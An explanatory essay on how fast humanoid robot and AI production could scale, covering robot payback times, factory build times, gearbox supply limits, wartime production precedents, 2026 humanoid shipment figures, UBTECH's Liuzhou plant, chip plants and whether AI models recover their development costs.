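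The industrial humanoids on sale in 2026 belong near the bottom right of the table. The Shenzhen company UBTECH said in January that its latest model, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year for 590 million yuan, or about $96,000 each, according to figures in Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Working at half human speed for 100 hours a week, a $96,000 robot takes 64 weeks to pay for itself if the work is worth $30 an hour. Factory wages in China are much lower, and at $8 an hour it would take more than four and a half years.

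The bank J.P. Morgan is somewhat more optimistic, estimating in November 2026 that the cost of humanoids was "nearing parity" with the cost of labour, as reported in Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*. But a robot at exact parity costs as much over its working life as the people it replaces, so it only just pays for itself before it wears out. To pay for itself in a few weeks, a robot would have to be much cheaper, much faster, or both.

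Payback times this short also require wages to stay where they are. AI chips already earn far less than a human wage. A $30,000 chip that did a $30-an-hour job around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, just like Binder's robot. But Anthropic was paying only about $2 an hour for the equivalent of an H100 in 2024, and at that rate a $30,000 chip takes more than 20 months to earn back its price, before electricity. Much of the gap exists because chips can't yet do most jobs. But even if they could, their owners would compete with one another, and the rent would fall towards what chips cost to make and run. Similarly, the first robot owners might recover their money in weeks, but competition would force later owners to accept less per hour.

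### Paying for the factory as well

Forethought considers its own figure of five months too short for the time robots would take to double in number. One reason is that the $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the factory, because manufacturers spread the cost of a building over many years of production, say ten. If the number of robots has to double in one year, manufacturers need a lot of new factory space at once and must spread its cost over one year's production instead of ten. The factory's share of the price then rises tenfold, or fivefold if the doubling takes two years.

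Forethought argues that two years is long enough to absorb this, because a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8 times, but the conclusion survives. Suppose the factory accounts for a share s of the $100,000, and let d be the doubling time in years. Robots can pay for their successors, factories included, when

240,000 × d = 100,000 × (1 − s) + 100,000 × s × 10/d

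If factory cost is a fifth of the price, d is 1.1 years. If it is half, d is about 1.6 years. Even if it were the entire price, d would be only slightly over two years.

The other reason is that building factories faster costs more. Complex factories take one to two years to build, and Forethought thinks a five-month doubling would require building them in weeks. These two corrections lengthen its estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers the estimate to about a year by guessing that half of what a robot costs today goes to human office work that AI would do almost for free.

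A doubling time of two years has some precedent. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled at about that rate when demand was strong, using human labor. The world's stock of robots, however, most recently took six years to double.

### Building a robot factory

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money was no obstacle. They assumed ordinary engineers and factory workers would manage the expansion without help from the new robots.

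Denain and Rivière looked at how long car factories take to build, because a humanoid factory resembles one. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars in eight months. They conclude that six to nine months is possible in China when demand is urgent, though 10 to 12 is usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker there, and Ford switched a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

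If robots start work as soon as a new factory opens, then with nine months of construction and Binder's six-week payback period, the first robots have earned back their purchase price about ten months after construction begins. Raising the price from $30,000 to $100,000 adds 14 weeks. Moving the factory from China to a country where construction takes two years adds 15 months. Once payback takes only a few months, an investor gains more from building the factory faster than from making the robot cheaper.

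Staffing the factories should be less of an obstacle than the time needed to build them. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Most of these jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train workers during construction.

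### The gears that limit production

A finished robot factory still needs a supply of parts. Denain and Rivière compared the number of each component in a humanoid robot with the number made worldwide each year. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that demand from robots would hardly affect their markets. Precision reducers are in the tightest supply.

A reducer is a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Small electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so a light motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers of several types. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the yearly supply of each type would be enough for about 500,000 robots.

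This ceiling is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but it assumes that every reducer in the world would go into humanoids. If existing customers, such as makers of industrial robot arms, kept half of them, the ceiling would be 250,000. More elaborate hands would lower it further. Tesla's latest Optimus design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other manufacturers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Robots for warehouses and light manufacturing probably need only simple grippers.

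The limit on reducer output should also rise, because reducers are easier to make than chips. They need accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on existing plans. If demand surged, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Other parts would run short well before then unless their makers expanded too. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise position encoders would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, and the supply of planetary roller screws would be enough for 1.5 million.

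### What wartime production suggests

Denain and Rivière studied how much urgent demand can speed up manufacturing by collecting cases where a war forced it to speed up. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the faster growth to the slower.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2× |
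| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7× |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7× |

They take a wartime speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times from the cases they consider most comparable. They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and that rate is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. The speed-up would raise growth to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold a year, so production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

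Their final estimate is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and the supply of reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, would take at least a year to grow. They call 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AI that can do human work. His calculation assumes the whole economy can reorganise around building machines, and it averages over whole industries, so it misses a shortage of one kind of gearbox. The part-by-part estimate is more believable for the first three years.

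Nobody knows whether wartime production is a good guide to how fast robot production could grow. The profit from replacing manual workers could be a far larger incentive than any of these shocks, but companies can't order car factories to switch products as governments did in the 1940s. Even 10 million robots, each working at half human speed for 7,000 hours a year, would do the work of only 17.5 million people, while billions of people do physical work.

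### How many humanoids the world made in 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and had been doubling their output every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from almost nothing and because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

So far the trend has nearly held. Doubling every six months would mean about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first three quarters, including over 16,000 in the third. Reaching 64,000 would take about 26,000 more in the last quarter.

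Other firms' counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint's figures imply about 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000 and Frost & Sullivan 36,000, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026). IDC attributes 77.9% of shipments to China, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), whereas Smart Analytics Global puts Chinese companies' share at more than 97%.

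The main cause is probably disagreement over what counts as a humanoid. UBTECH says it sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half, nearly two-thirds of IDC's world total, but only 921 were full-size. Small robots are also much easier to make in quantity. The Chinese company PrimeBOT, whose personal robots start at about $3,000, went from its 5,000th unit to its 10,000th in 14 days, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. The same article reports that China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Morgan Stanley's mid-year forecast for China was half that, at 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*), so the higher figure presumably includes many small robots.

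The 36,000 robots in Frost & Sullivan's figures brought in $540 million. That is an average of $15,000 each, less than a sixth of the price of UBTECH's full-size machines. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places. A Counterpoint analyst says factories and warehouses are still testing whether humanoids work for them, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The shipment figures therefore show that Chinese companies can expand production quickly, but hardly any of these robots are paying for themselves by replacing factory workers.

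Forecasts for 2030 are well below the demand-surge estimates. IDC expects 750,000 humanoids a year, and J.P. Morgan expects the United States to make 300,000 to 400,000. Meeting IDC's forecast would take 1.5 times the present supply of reducers, and manufacturers already plan to make more than that.

### The factory where robots build robots

On 12 September 2026, UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, that it describes as "robots building robots". If that were literally true, the plant would be an early example of the loop that rapid growth depends on.

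UBTECH's humanoids take boxes off pallets, stack them, load parts and move them around the plant, according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*. In final assembly, the plant uses robot arms, powered lifting arms, driverless carts and worktables that turn 360 degrees. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of testing.

People still do much of the assembly. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) reports that a humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, and that an automatic system supplies the screws and sets how tightly they go in. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* describes robot arms that help human workers tighten the screws and finish the parts. UBTECH hasn't published how many people work at the plant, what share of the hours robots work, what the plant cost or how many robots it has made. Without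 the cost, outsiders can't calculate the plant's payback time.

The output figures are targets too. UBTECH designed the plant to finish a robot every ten minutes and to make 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, less than one shift's 2,000-hour year, and a plant that never stopped would make more than 52,000 a year. UBTECH may plan to run a single shift, ten minutes may be a best case, or the company may not expect to get the parts or orders for more. An earlier line in Foshan has the same yearly capacity but takes 30 minutes per robot, which implies about 5,000 hours, or two and a half shifts. Newsgd's *China's first automated humanoid robot line* dates the Foshan line's opening to 29 March, so UBTECH's claim to have the world's first plant on this scale depends on counting only industrial humanoids.

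A lack of orders may well be what limits production. UBTECH announced in November 2025 that it would be able to make 5,000 industrial humanoids a year by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027, so the new plant's capacity is ahead of schedule. But sales of 921 full-size robots in half a year would use less than a fifth of that plant's capacity. The company has since raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series to 5,000, which would require far higher sales in the second half of the year. It delivered about a thousand in 2025, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

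Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, plans to employ 500 people at a factory meant to make 10,000 humanoids a year. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, each robot takes 100 hours of human work, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. Having robots do all of that work would cut the price of a $30,000 robot by a tenth and that of a $96,000 robot by only about 3%. The remaining cost is mostly parts made by other companies. UBTECH's vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that without China's suppliers, mass-producing complex components at a competitive cost would be extremely difficult. To speed up their own production much, robots would also have to work in the reducer factories and help build more of them.

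### Chip plants and power stations

Robots and AI models also need chips, and chip plants take much longer to build than robot factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Memory chips, which hold a model's parameters while it runs, come from similar plants.

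Construction times vary more for power stations. A solar farm can be built in about a year once the developer has land and a grid connection, though getting the connection may take longer than building the farm. The Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor in the US state of Georgia took ten years, from 2013 to 2023.

A chip plant takes three and a half years to build, so its owner has to predict demand that far ahead. If demand doubles every year, it will grow 11-fold in that time, and a company that builds only for today's demand will be able to meet less than a tenth of demand when the plant opens. But if the company builds for 11-fold growth and demand grows by only 50% a year, it will have almost three times the capacity it can sell. Chipmakers have more to fear from overbuilding, which can ruin them, than from underbuilding, which only loses them sales. Many will therefore build less than an AI boom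 would need until they are sure the boom is real, and until then a shortage of hardware will limit how many copies of AI models can run.

Construction delays matter most at the start. Once companies have plants under construction every year, new ones open every year, and output can grow quickly even though each plant takes just as long to build.

### Models that go out of date

AI developers also have to recover the cost of researching and training a model before a better one replaces it. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, have suggested that each model earns back its cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, more expensive model.

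Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tested this on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they counted all the company's sales between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and its replacement by GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They published the analysis in January 2026 and revised it in March, after learning that the models cost more to run than they had thought.

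| OpenAI during GPT-5's four months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to run the models | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

GPT-5 lasted four months, and gross profit of $500 million a month over that time covered less than half of its $5 billion development cost. Recovering the full amount would have taken ten months at that rate, or about eight if profits had kept growing as fast as OpenAI's revenue, which was tripling each year. After paying for staff, marketing and administration, OpenAI had almost nothing left to put toward the development cost. It also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement.

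The $5 billion figure is rough. Sevilla and colleagues started counting after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, in April 2025. Starting earlier would raise the estimate, while assigning part of the cost to later models, which also used some of the research, would lower it. Investors may willingly fund a loss-making model that attracts customers and leads to a profitable one, but the calculation is evidence against the claim that each model pays for itself.

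Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers in October 2025, though this number is very uncertain. Spread across that many copies, the $5 billion development cost comes to about $700 each, a few days' pay for a skilled person. OpenAI's revenue was less than $7 per digital worker per day and its gross profit a little over $2, with 40% to 50% of the computing serving people who paid nothing. A digital worker that brought in $10 a day in gross profit would have covered its share of the development cost in about 70 days.

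Competition keeps the model's earnings low and its life short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed level of ability sells for about 43% of its original price after four months. A model's developer therefore has much less time to recover its investment than a person who pays for an education, which stays useful for decades. Developers would do better with less competition, or with models that learn so much about a customer's business that the customer is reluctant to switch.

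### Which waits copying removes

Once the first AI worker or robot has been developed, copies of it don't need the 20-year upbringing that a human worker does. If chips are idle, another AI worker can start within minutes, and it is worth running if its owner expects it to earn more than its electricity costs. An extra robot from an existing factory takes longer to pay for itself, from six weeks on Binder's assumptions to several years at UBTECH's prices and Chinese wages. Even several years is short compared with the time it takes to raise and educate a child.

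Factories, chip plants and power stations still take time to build, although AI and robots could shorten the labour. Suppose on-site work takes 60% of a two-year project, and robots do it around the clock, working four times as many hours as human crews. The on-site work then falls from about 14 months to less than four, and the whole project from 24 months to 13. The other ten months or so are spent waiting for permits, for concrete to set, for equipment from equally busy suppliers, and for test runs. More copies of an AI engineer would barely shorten most of these waits. A company could save some of the time by applying for permits and ordering equipment before it knew whether it would need the plant.
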